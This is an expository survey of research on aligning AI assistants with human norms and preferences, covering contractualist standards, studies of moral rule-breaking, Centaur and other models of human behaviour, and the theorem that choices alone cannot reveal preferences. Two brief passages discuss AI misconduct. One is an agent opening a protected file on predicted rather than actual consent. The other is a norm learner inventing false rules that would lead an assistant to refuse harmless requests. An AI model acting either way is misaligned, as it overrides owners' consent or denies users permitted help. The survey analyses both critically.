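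The answers developers collect may not measure welfare. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, most may say yes. Adding up those answers shows what users would enjoy, but not whether copying an author's work is acceptable.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role, much as drivers follow the rules of the road. They argue that developers already do this without saying so. The people who rate a language model's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally like it.

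For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending that one is best. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm other people on the user's behalf. It still has to infer each user's goals, so inverse planning remains useful, but the standard determines how it may act on those goals.

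Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by a system negotiate its standards. This is a form of contractualism, which bases right and wrong on what people could agree to. They expect people to agree on rules for a particular kind of system more easily than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. If people can't agree, each party can often run its own system, as long as it does little harm to others. Where the harm would be serious, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that negotiation will produce at least minimal safety standards. This depends on the weaker parties having some bargaining power, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that fair agreements need political institutions as well as algorithms. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the proposal and asks developers to use each model's governing documents to state and justify the standards for its role.

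### When people let someone jump the queue

Cases that nobody foresaw always come up, so an assistant that follows standards also has to know when an exception is acceptable. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied this using the rule against jumping a queue. They recruited 407 people online and kept the data from the 301 who passed attention checks. Each participant read about a queue at a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In one scenario, a customer eating soup has dropped their spoon and wants another. Participants judged whether jumping the queue was acceptable. They also estimated how long it would delay the others, how much the person would gain, and what would happen if people could always jump the queue for that reason.

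*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a related study with 403 participants that also varied whether the person had already waited once. For example, someone who queued for an apple and found it rotten has already waited their turn.

Awad and colleagues propose that people judge such cases in three ways. They can quickly apply the rule, think about the outcome, or think about what everyone could agree to. The last has two main versions.

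One is universalisation, which means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested it with a story about 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, no harm follows, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. One of them, John, wants to use it. In the model, the probability that people find this acceptable is

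P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + b))

Here n is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, U(n) is the total utility if they all did, τ is how strongly utility affects the judgement, and b is a general leaning towards yes or no. Suppose using the hook adds 1 to each user's utility, losing the fish subtracts 15 from the group's total, τ = 0.5 and b = 0. If three people are interested, U(3) = 3 and the probability is 82 per cent. If ten are interested, U(10) = −5 and the probability falls to 8 per cent. A model based only on the effect of John's own hook gives 62 per cent in both cases.

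The experimenters varied how many people were interested in using the hook and made it clear that the others would not use it. Levine and colleagues report that judgements depended on the number interested, as universalisation predicts and the simple rule and outcome models do not. In another experiment, they asked people to assess explanations for why an act was wrong. For problems like overfishing, people accepted universalisation ("if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad") in 77 per cent of responses, unfairness in 32 per cent and harm in 20 per cent. For acts that hurt someone directly, they accepted harm in 90 per cent of responses, but also universalisation in 52 per cent.

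The other version is virtual bargaining, which means asking what the people affected would agree to if they could discuss it. For example, you might take some coffee from a colleague's desk because you know they would let you and would expect the same favour from you.

These ways of judging can give different answers about the same request. Suppose five people are waiting at a deli, the wait is five minutes, and someone asks to go first because they only want a glass of tap water, which takes ten seconds.

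- **Rule:** Nobody may jump the queue, so the answer is no.
- **Outcome:** Going first saves this person 300 seconds and delays the others by 5 × 10 = 50 seconds in total, so the answer is yes. But the sum is the same for someone who wants a can of soda that also takes ten seconds, and Awad and colleagues think jumping the queue for a soda is probably unacceptable.
- **Universalisation:** Few people want only water, so the queue would still work if they all felt free to skip it. Everyone in the queue wants to buy something, so if buyers felt free to skip it, there would be no queue.
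- **Virtual bargaining:** Today, the five people waiting would only lose time, so they have no selfish reason to agree. They do have one if the bargain covers future visits. If each customer wants only water on one visit in 50, the exception saves them an average of (300 − 50) / 50 = 5 seconds per visit.

### Resource-rational contractualism

An assistant that can reason in all these ways has to decide which to use. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply resource rationality to this choice in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*.

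The starting point is an ideal agreement, the one that everyone affected would negotiate with perfect information and unlimited time. One way to define it is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the arrangement with the highest product of people's gains, measured against having no agreement. If one arrangement gives two neighbours gains of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each, the first has the larger sum (10 rather than 8), but the Nash solution selects the second because its product is larger (16 rather than 9). Multiplying the gains penalises an agreement that leaves someone with almost nothing.

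Nobody can negotiate like this over every decision, so Levine and colleagues list mechanisms that approximate the ideal with less effort. These mechanisms work by simulating the negotiation or reusing an old result, and by settling many cases at once.

| | Settle this case | Settle how much each person's welfare counts | Settle a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real negotiation | A meeting of those affected | Health bodies setting priorities | A legislature |
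| Simulated negotiation | Virtual bargaining | Inferring what weight a decision gives each person | Universalisation |
| Stored result | A precedent | Agreed weights | A familiar rule |

The system then chooses the mechanism m with the highest value of

E[Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x) − C(m, x)]

where x is the arrangement that m leads to, each Δu is one person's gain from it, and C covers computing, storage and the trouble of asking people. Suppose that in a routine case a rule achieves an expected product of 10 with a cost of 1, and virtual bargaining achieves 12 with a cost of 5. The rule comes out ahead, by 9 to 7. If the case is so unusual that the rule achieves only 2, bargaining is better, by 7 to 1.

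The formula doesn't settle what scale to use for each person's gains, so the designer has to choose one, much as someone adding up preferences has to choose weights. Measuring one person's gains in units half as large doubles the product. This doesn't change which arrangement has the highest product, but it can make further thinking seem worthwhile.

The experiment uses a simpler version, in which a prompt tells a language model how to reason. Levine and colleagues developed the prompts on 130 stories about a stranger who offers a man named Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. In hard cases, Hank would get more than a million dollars for something minor, such as sticking a few plastic forks in the lawn. The neighbour would presumably agree in return for a share, so the correct answer is to break the rule. In easy cases, Hank would get less than $20 for serious damage, such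 as breaking every window.

The main test used 120 easy and 120 hard cases about AI agents. In one, an agent has to decide whether to open a protected file whose owner it can't contact. The researchers gave DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini four different prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Text generated |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer yes or no | Reasonable, but lower on hard cases | Very little |
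| Apply familiar rules | High on easy cases, low on hard ones | Little |
| Simulate a bargain | Nearly perfect on both | The most |
| Choose between rules and bargaining | High on easy cases, better than rules on hard ones | In between |

In the last condition, the model was instructed to simulate a bargain only if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. This helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model.

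The results show that a prompt can make these models spend more effort on harder cases. They are much weaker evidence that the models' moral judgement improved. The researchers defined the correct answers as what a bargain would produce, then told the models to simulate a bargain and treat the result as the moral answer. Every hard case combined a large benefit with a minor harm, and every easy case combined a small benefit with a major harm, so a model that only compared benefit with harm would probably have done just as well. A better test would include people who refuse a profitable offer, such as a neighbour who won't allow forks in the lawn at any price.

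### Learning a community's norms by watching

Many norms are unwritten, so a newcomer has to infer them from what people do. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, model this with norm-augmented Markov games, which are Markov decision processes with several agents. Each agent pursues its own reward and has beliefs about which norms the others follow. An agent that breaks a norm incurs a penalty proportional to how strongly it believes in that norm.

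The agents in their simulation collect apples, which grow back more slowly when a nearby river is polluted. Possible norms include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory, and obligations, such as cleaning the river when it is more than 30 per cent polluted. A learner assumes that everyone else knows the norms and mostly obeys them, so it treats behaviour that goes against an agent's own interests as evidence of a norm.

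Suppose an agent standing beside a neighbour's apples would leave them alone with probability 0.2 if there were no norm against taking them and 0.9 if there were one. Each time a learner sees an agent leave the apples alone, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of 4.5. A learner that starts out 5 per cent confident in the norm is 52 per cent confident after two observations and 96 per cent after four. It then leaves the apples alone too, which gives the next newcomer another example, so shared norms can become stable without anyone enforcing them.

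A learner that watched three experienced agents picked up most of their five norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps needed by model-free methods, which learn habits by trial and error without a model of the environment. The figure for model-free methods comes from earlier work by others, not a side-by-side test. Much of the saving in experience comes from knowledge that the designers supplied, because the learner started with a list of 68 possible norms, a reasonably accurate model of the environment and a built-in preference for complying with norms. It also needs more computation per step.

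The learner also believed in many norms that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the five real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it believed in were real. For example, the other agents kept the river clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while the river was very dirty, and it concluded that moving was then forbidden. It also gave only 40 per cent probability to a real obligation to pay the cleaner, because the agent who owed the payment often failed to catch up with the cleaner. An assistant with these faults would refuse harmless requests and overlook real duties that people struggle to meet.

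When newcomers replaced old agents, a prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived only 50 steps. The group's obligations disappeared even when agents lived 600 steps, partly because agents kept changing which norms they followed and abandoned half-finished duties. Three learners with no experienced agents to copy also came to agree on norms, but many of these served no purpose.

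### From what people judge to what machines should do

A group can therefore share a useless norm, and real groups share some harmful ones. Awad and colleagues describe their work as descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right as opposed to what is right. Findings about what people think is right don't establish what is right without a further premise.

An assistant doesn't need that premise to warn its user that the people in the queue will probably object, because the warning only requires predicting their reactions. It does need a premise to decide whether to help the user push in, and "do what most people find acceptable" is a poor one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most of the people rating a system's answers don't notice a form of discrimination, the system will learn to discriminate. They suggest giving more weight to the people whom the harm affects most,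 who also tend to know more about it. Whose judgement should count is a moral decision that experiments on moral judgement can't settle.

Contractualism starts from the better premise that a rule gets its authority from people's agreement. Models of moral judgement then help to estimate what people would agree to. But Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all," and *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* applies his objection to virtual bargaining. If an AI agent opens the protected file because it predicts that the owner would have agreed, the owner still hasn't agreed. The prediction is a better excuse if the agent can undo what it did and tells the owner afterwards, but a poor one if the agent could have asked first.

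Even a sound judgement about a person may not apply to a machine. Participants in the queue experiments read stories in which the facts were certain, such as a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar. An assistant usually has only its user's word for such facts. Many people may also use the same assistant, which changes the answer to "what if everyone did that?" One person in a queue of 20 who skips ahead because they think their reason is good enough makes the others wait only a little longer, but if all 20 have an assistant that accepts the same reason, nobody is left to give way.

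## Testing a model against people, and learning one from their behaviour

Most of the evidence so far has been a correlation between a model's answers and people's average answers. But an assistant usually helps one person at a time, and an average may not describe anyone. Suppose half the participants in a keys-and-gems experiment are sure that the player wants the red gem, and the other half are sure the player wants the blue one. Their average rating for red is 50 per cent. A model that answers 50 per cent matches this average exactly, even though none of the participants was undecided.

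Correlation also ignores how far apart the answers are. If people rate three explanations at 20, 50 and 80, a model that rates them at 45, 50 and 55 correlates perfectly with their ratings but hardly distinguishes between the explanations.

### Scoring single choices

Researchers can avoid both problems by scoring the model on each choice that each person makes. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood,

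NLL = −(1/T) Σ ln p(choice)

where p(choice) is the probability that the model gave beforehand to what the person then did, and T is the number of choices. Lower scores are better. With two options, guessing scores 0.69, and a model that always gives 80 per cent to the option the person takes scores 0.22. Overconfidence is costly, since a choice that the model considered only 1 per cent likely adds 4.6 to the sum.

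People are inconsistent, so no model can score zero. If someone drinks tea on seven mornings out of ten and coffee on the rest, with no apparent pattern, the best prediction is a 70 per cent chance of tea every morning, which scores 0.61. Researchers call the best achievable performance the noise ceiling. For average ratings, they often estimate it by comparing the ratings of one half of the participants with those of the other, as CogGym did. But the ceiling depends on what researchers record. If this person drinks coffee after a bad night, a researcher who also records sleep could predict much better.

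A model can score well on the data used to build it by memorising its peculiarities, so researchers hold some data back for testing. A model that also predicts new people well isn't tied to particular individuals, but it may still be tied to the tasks they did. Testing on new tasks is harder, and the result depends on how new the tasks are. Popov (2023) sets a demanding standard for theories of memory: a theory should predict exactly what an individual will do in any new memory task, using no information about that person except their results on a separate, standard set of tests. An AI assistant faces a similar challenge when it has watched someone cook and now has to help them pack for a holiday.

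Researchers also remove parts of a model to see whether its predictions get worse, as in the tests of CLIPS without words or without actions. If the predictions get worse, the model relies on the missing part, but people may not. If they don't, another part may be doing the same job.

Even a good score on single choices can be misleading if the model is given the person's previous choice. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. One pays out more often, until the odds suddenly swap. If the person switches once in 100 turns, a model that predicts only that people will repeat their last choice is right on 98 of the 99 turns it can predict. But when it plays by itself, it tends to stay with the same machine after the odds have swapped, because it ignores winnings. An assistant that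 plans several steps ahead needs a model that can also simulate what a person would do.

### Learning a theory from thousands of gambles

Researchers can train a neural network on people's choices instead of writing a model by hand, but the network may predict them well without anyone understanding why.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) combined the two approaches in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected people's choices between pairs of gambles in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many problems as in the largest earlier dataset. They then built networks that had the structure of a theory but learned its details from the data.

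The simplest network followed expected utility theory. It valued a gamble at

V = Σ u(xᵢ) pᵢ

where xᵢ is a possible payoff, pᵢ its probability, and u a curve that the network learned. Choices followed the Boltzmann rule. The learned curve had features that economists had already proposed, such as each extra dollar being worth less than the one before, but it predicted choices better than any of their formulas. Peterson and colleagues then relaxed the theory's assumptions one at a time. The table shows how often each model favoured the gamble that most people chose.

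| What the network could learn | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| A subjective value for each payoff | 81.41% |
| Also a subjective weight for each probability, as in prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Any relation between the two gambles and the choice | 84.81% |

They also tried a model between the last two, a network that could combine payoffs and probabilities in any way but had to value each gamble separately. It improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory had improved on expected utility. The largest gain came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. How much people value a chance of $20 therefore seems to depend on what else is on offer, so an assistant that stores one fixed value for each outcome will mispredict some of their choices.

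The unrestricted network gave little insight into why, so Peterson and colleagues looked for the problems that classic theories predicted badly. Many of these had one gamble that was better than the other whatever the outcome, or set a likely loss against high uncertainty. This suggested that people use different strategies for different problems.

Their final model has two utility curves and two probability curves, and a small network sets how much weight each curve gets based on both gambles. When one gamble is better whatever happens, the model predicts that people will choose the worse one with a fixed probability, which it learns from the data. It predicted the majority choice on 84.15 per cent of problems, almost as often as the unrestricted network, and needed less data. One of its utility curves gives extra weight to losses and one of its probability curves exaggerates small chances,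 so it includes much of prospect theory as a special case.

A newer version of prospect theory beat the original when the dataset was about as large as those in earlier experiments, but the original was slightly better with more data. The findings also held for a second group of participants and 1,000 problems. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the final model to individuals, its mean squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard formula from prospect theory. This gain is modest, and all the problems were gambles with money.

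### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a single model intended to predict human behaviour in any psychological experiment that can be described in words.

Psych-101 is a dataset of 160 published experiments rewritten as text. It contains 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people, on tasks that include gambling, memory, learning categories and planning. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. It gives the instructions, then a line for each turn that records details such as which key the person pressed and how many points they got.

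Binz and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the participants' responses in these transcripts. They left its 70 billion parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of that number. During training, they scored Centaur only on its predictions of the human responses, not of the instructions. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

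They trained it on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101:

- a familiar planning task with a new cover story, in which people travel by magic carpet instead of by spaceship;
- a slot-machine task with three machines, when the most similar task in the training data had two;
- questions based on a law school admission test, although Psych-101 has no experiments on logical reasoning.

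The table gives the negative log-likelihoods.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the response a person made, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models. It predicted new participants' responses better than those models did in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. On logical reasoning, it scored better than Llama but typically assigned people's answers a probability of only about 19 per cent.

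Namazova and colleagues note that the comparison puts the traditional cognitive models at a disadvantage, because each had a single set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the earlier part of their transcript. Psychologists usually fit a cognitive model's parameters to each person. In the test with three machines, the cognitive model also had to use parameters from the task with two, which may explain much of its poor score.

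### Failures when Centaur runs by itself or the task changes

Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play by itself. In one slot-machine game it earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and it explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did.

Namazova and colleagues ran the same game and looked at how choices depended on the number of turns left. People explore more with six turns left than with one, because they can use what they learn in later turns. Centaur didn't reproduce this effect, even though the game was in its training data. A model can therefore earn a reward similar to people's without adjusting its choices to the number of turns left as people do.

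In the game where the odds swap, Centaur's predictions were better than Llama's, but it adapted less well when playing by itself. In some runs, it chose the same machine to the end, whereas people usually switch within several turns. The data for this test came from a standard learning model instead of people, so it is weaker evidence about how human-like Centaur's predictions are.

The researchers also used a card-sorting test that was not in the training data. Participants have to work out a hidden rule, such as sorting by colour, which changes without warning. Centaur kept using the old rule, or lost track of the right one, much more often than people did. A cognitive model written for this test predicted and simulated people's choices better than Centaur did.

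Bowers and colleagues (2025) report in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, can make Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways. In one example, summarised in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur had matched people well on tests of remembering short lists, but it could also recall lists of up to 64 items perfectly. When it did fail, it lost the whole list, while people usually remember part of it. Centaur can probably recall such long lists because they stay in the text it is reading, so nothing forces it to forget them.

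These failures are evidence against the claim that Centaur can simulate people in any experiment that words can describe, although it was still accurate in the tests it passed. The difference between passing those tests and simulating people in general matters for an assistant, because everyday life varies more than Psych-101 does. For example, an assistant that assumed its user could remember 64 items would not offer to write them a shopping list.

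### Is a good prediction an explanation?

Other objections would apply even if Centaur made no such errors. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that it models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism that produces the behaviour. A real theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur's method could fit such results as easily as real data if someone trained it on them. Orr and colleagues also point out that many of the original experiments used pictures and time limits, while Centaur read a description, and that nobody has tested people on the descriptions.

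Binz and colleagues offer the partial reply that Centaur correctly predicted 64 per cent of people's moves in a set of economic games, but only 35 per cent of the moves of artificial players with similar statistics. So the trained model is specific to people. This doesn't answer the objection about mechanism, since a model trained on the artificial players might have predicted them better than it predicted people.

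Their stronger reply is that an opaque model can help researchers find a readable one. They demonstrated this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability:

1. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties.
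2. They wrote this strategy as a formula. It fitted better than the theories in the original study, with a score of 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, but Centaur scored 72.5.
3. They looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.
4. They replaced the strict order of the two rules with a weighted average. The new formula scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and a person can read it.

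This was a single case study of a simple task, but it suggests that prediction and explanation can support each other. Orr and colleagues themselves praise the dataset and how easily Centaur can be applied to new experiments.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, criticise a further inference, from behaving like people to thinking like them, which they call the ascription fallacy. To show that it fails, they tested other language models on the planning task with spaceships. These models weren't trained on the task but could look up information about its structure. Some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and some also matched brain activity closely. If such different systems can all match the data, a match is weak evidence about how any of them works. However, the test covers only one task, so it doesn't show that these models could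 replace Centaur across all 160 experiments.

The claim that Centaur is general has also drawn criticism. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, argue that a model is general only if it performs well on tasks that differ in structure, and they count the procedure the model uses as part of the task. On this definition, Centaur has done only one task, which is to read the start of a story about someone in an experiment and continue it. All 12,720 pairs of its 160 experiments therefore differ only in their opening text.

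A defender of Centaur could object that the definition settles the question in advance, since a brain could also be said to do one task, choosing the next movement. Orr and colleagues would presumably answer that people use different procedures for memory and for gambling. Centaur's network might do so too, and studying its internal workings, as Binz and colleagues suggest, could help to settle the matter. An assistant's designer can leave that question open but needs to know whether the model stays accurate in new situations.

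### What much smaller models can do

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this by training 14 language models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Model size hardly mattered for new participants in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their own copy of Centaur, which has 70 billion, once training could change enough of the smaller model. Training on people's behaviour improved the score about ten times as much as using a larger model did.

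The results were very different on 18 experiments outside the training data. The table shows negative log-likelihoods averaged over experiments, so these values are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of the trained models | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| Best model without this training | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Trained models that beat it | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

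The trained models had similar accuracy on familiar experiments, as if they had reached the noise ceiling, but their accuracy on new experiments varied widely, with larger models doing better. Most of the trained models were smaller than the untrained one in the comparison, which had 14 billion parameters. Even so, the result shows that accuracy on familiar experiments is a poor predictor of accuracy on new ones.

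Oh and Gobet also examined a suspicion about Centaur. Other researchers had found that it stayed fairly accurate on some tasks without the instructions, or when it could see only the person's past choices. It might therefore be relying on simple patterns, such as people repeating themselves. Oh and Gobet removed information from the transcripts in stages and measured how much of the models' predictive success remained:

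R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − NLL before)

Here k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing, so R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. Without instructions, R averaged 0.84 over 27 experiments. Also replacing details with vague phrases, such as "some points" instead of the number of points, lowered it to −0.12. With past choices alone, it was −0.26.

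So these models depend on what participants saw and were told. The negative values mean the models did worse than guessing, and some of this loss may come from the transcripts being unlike those in training. In a further test, shuffling the earlier turns made little difference in a task where their order carried no information, but it changed the predictions in a task where each question depended on the previous answer.

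Oh and Gobet recommend using their models to estimate noise ceilings, which show how much a readable theory could still improve, but only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. They don't present the models as theories of the mind.

### Predicting choices without knowing what people want

An aligned assistant needs to know which of a person's choices reflect what they want and which are mistakes. A model that only predicts choices, such as Centaur, doesn't have to make this distinction. It could predict a regretful smoker's next cigarette equally well whether it represented smoking as a wish or as a failure of self-control. A mathematical proof shows that observers can't tell which it is from choices alone without further assumptions.

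A readable model has the same problem. In the final model by Peterson and colleagues, the extra weight on losses is part of the utility curve, and the exaggeration of small chances is part of the probability curve. The model's accuracy doesn't justify treating the first as a preference and the second as an error. Some people may want to avoid losses, while others may overreact to them and regret it later.

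People in that study err most clearly when they choose a gamble that is worse whatever happens. We call these choices mistakes because we assume that people prefer more money to less, which the choices themselves don't establish. The network learns only how often people make such choices. An assistant that copied its predictions would sometimes pick the worse gamble on a person's behalf.

If a model's estimate of someone's impatience changes between settings, that can be a sign that the model has left something out. Researchers can't check for this in Psych-101 because, as Oh and Gobet point out, the dataset doesn't track individuals across experiments. Binz and colleagues also say it contains little information about individual differences and draws mostly on people in rich Western countries.

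### Learning one person's rules from comparisons

Centaur learns from many people and can represent almost any pattern. The kidney-allocation model by Cousins and colleagues instead learns from one person's comparisons between pairs of patients and can represent only certain kinds of rule.

Cousins and colleagues derive these limits from a few assumptions. Swapping the order of two patients shouldn't change who gets the kidney. The choice between patients A and C should follow from how each compares with B. And the features of a patient should contribute separately, except where the model explicitly allows one to change the effect of another. In the simplest case, the probability of choosing patient x over patient y is

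P(x over y) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(yᵢ)])

where hᵢ is the person's rule for feature i, such as years on the waiting list, and σ converts a difference in total score into a probability.

To test whether the method could recover a known rule, they simulated a person who gives a patient one point for having any dependants, one for waiting more than six years, and one for gaining more years of life than the other patient. Suppose patient A has two children and has waited seven years, while patient B has no children, has waited one year and would gain more years of life. A leads by two points to one. Because the simulation includes random noise, this person picks A about 84 per cent of the time. A standard model that multiplies each feature by a weight would score 12 years of waiting much higher than seven, but this person gives both one point. The new model recovered both thresholds and predicted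 76 per cent of the choices, compared with 74 per cent for the standard model.

The real data came from 15 people in one study and 40 in another. For each person, the researchers trained the models on 70 per cent of the choices and tested them on the rest. The new model predicted 90 per cent of the test choices correctly in both studies, and the standard model predicted 90 per cent in the first and 89 per cent in the second, so accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer either model.

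A reader can learn more from the readable rules than from the standard model. According to the rule learned for one participant, having any dependants counted heavily but the number made little difference, and extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependants. The standard model showed that dependants were important to this participant but missed both details. However, nobody knows the correct rules for real people, so a readable rule may still be wrong.

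The assumptions may also be too strict. The formula scores each patient independently of the other, but Peterson and colleagues got their largest improvement by dropping that restriction. People may compare patients differently from how they compare gambles, but a designer would have to test this before relying on the formula.

A readable rule can't show whether a participant ignores the number of dependants because of a moral view or to save effort, but it gives a developer something specific to ask about. If the participant sees the rule and says that three children should count for more than one, the developer has evidence that ignoring the number was a shortcut, and that an assistant acting for this person should not copy it.

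## What cannot be inferred from behaviour, and what a wrong model costs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's choices alone never show which of them are mistakes. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p, which together produce a policy π, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation:

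p(R) = π

The setup makes the assistant's task as easy as possible, because the assistant understands the environment perfectly and knows the person's whole policy π, so it can already predict everything the person will do. It only has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

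Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward changes neither the person's behaviour nor the order of their preferences. Observers can resolve some other ambiguities by watching a perfectly rational person in more environments, but more observation doesn't help here because the assistant already knows what the person would do in every environment.

### Three useless explanations of a smoker

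Suppose a smoker can either smoke or abstain, and smokes every day. Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs of planner and reward function that would fit this policy or any other.

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Smoke |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Smoke |
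| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Smoke |

The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy pair reverses the signs of both the planner and the rewards, and the two reversals cancel out.

All three pairs predict daily smoking, and so does the more sensible explanation that the person wants to quit but gives in to craving. These explanations imply very different kinds of help. Under the indifferent pair, nothing the assistant does matters. Under the greedy pair, people never make mistakes, so the assistant should supply cigarettes. Under the anti-greedy pair, the assistant should hide the cigarettes, which this smoker might welcome, but it should also take away their lunch for the same reason.

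These explanations make all the same predictions about the smoker but imply different actions for the assistant. One could object that scientists manage even though endless theories fit any set of facts. But their situation is different, because an engineer can use either of two physics theories that make all the same predictions.

### How much an assistant could lose

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret, the difference between the reward the best policy would get and the reward the assistant's policy gets. They adapt a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

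Suppose that under a reward function R, the best policy earns M, the worst earns m and the assistant's policy earns v. The assistant's regret is then M − v. If the person's real reward function is −R, the best policy earns −m and the assistant's earns −v, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2.

If one action is worth +1 and the other −1, M − m is 2. An assistant that always picks the same action risks a regret of 2. One that flips a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever action is the good one, so with no assumptions, flipping a coin is the safest policy. The worst case may be unlikely, but to judge that, the assistant needs some view about which planners and reward functions are plausible.

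### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Their argument has three steps:

1. Running a planner on a reward function produces the policy. A program for any pair that fits therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
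2. Each of the useless pairs adds only a few lines to the program for the policy.
3. The useless pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer than a less sensible one that predicts the same behaviour, because it has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to specify the size of the effect for each product and treat it as an error. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so one that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less probable. No observation can make up the difference, since both explanations predict the same behaviour.

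Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that the useless pairs are simple applies only to programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer. The conjecture could be wrong, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by storing their goals and biases. Even then, the sensible explanation would only be as short as the useless ones. Reversing the signs of its planner and reward function would also give an explanation of nearly the same length, with the opposite values.

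Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the useless pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three, but not a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

### What has to be added

People regularly infer what others want, and they often agree about what someone wants. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. These normative assumptions, as they call them, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. In the maze study by Rane and colleagues, for example, the participants and the program both relied on the assumption that walkers head for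 a goal they like.

A designer can build such shared assumptions into an assistant to protect against absurd explanations, but they settle fewer of the details. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People might agree that someone doesn't want to starve, but disagree about whether ignoring a patient's third child is a mistake.

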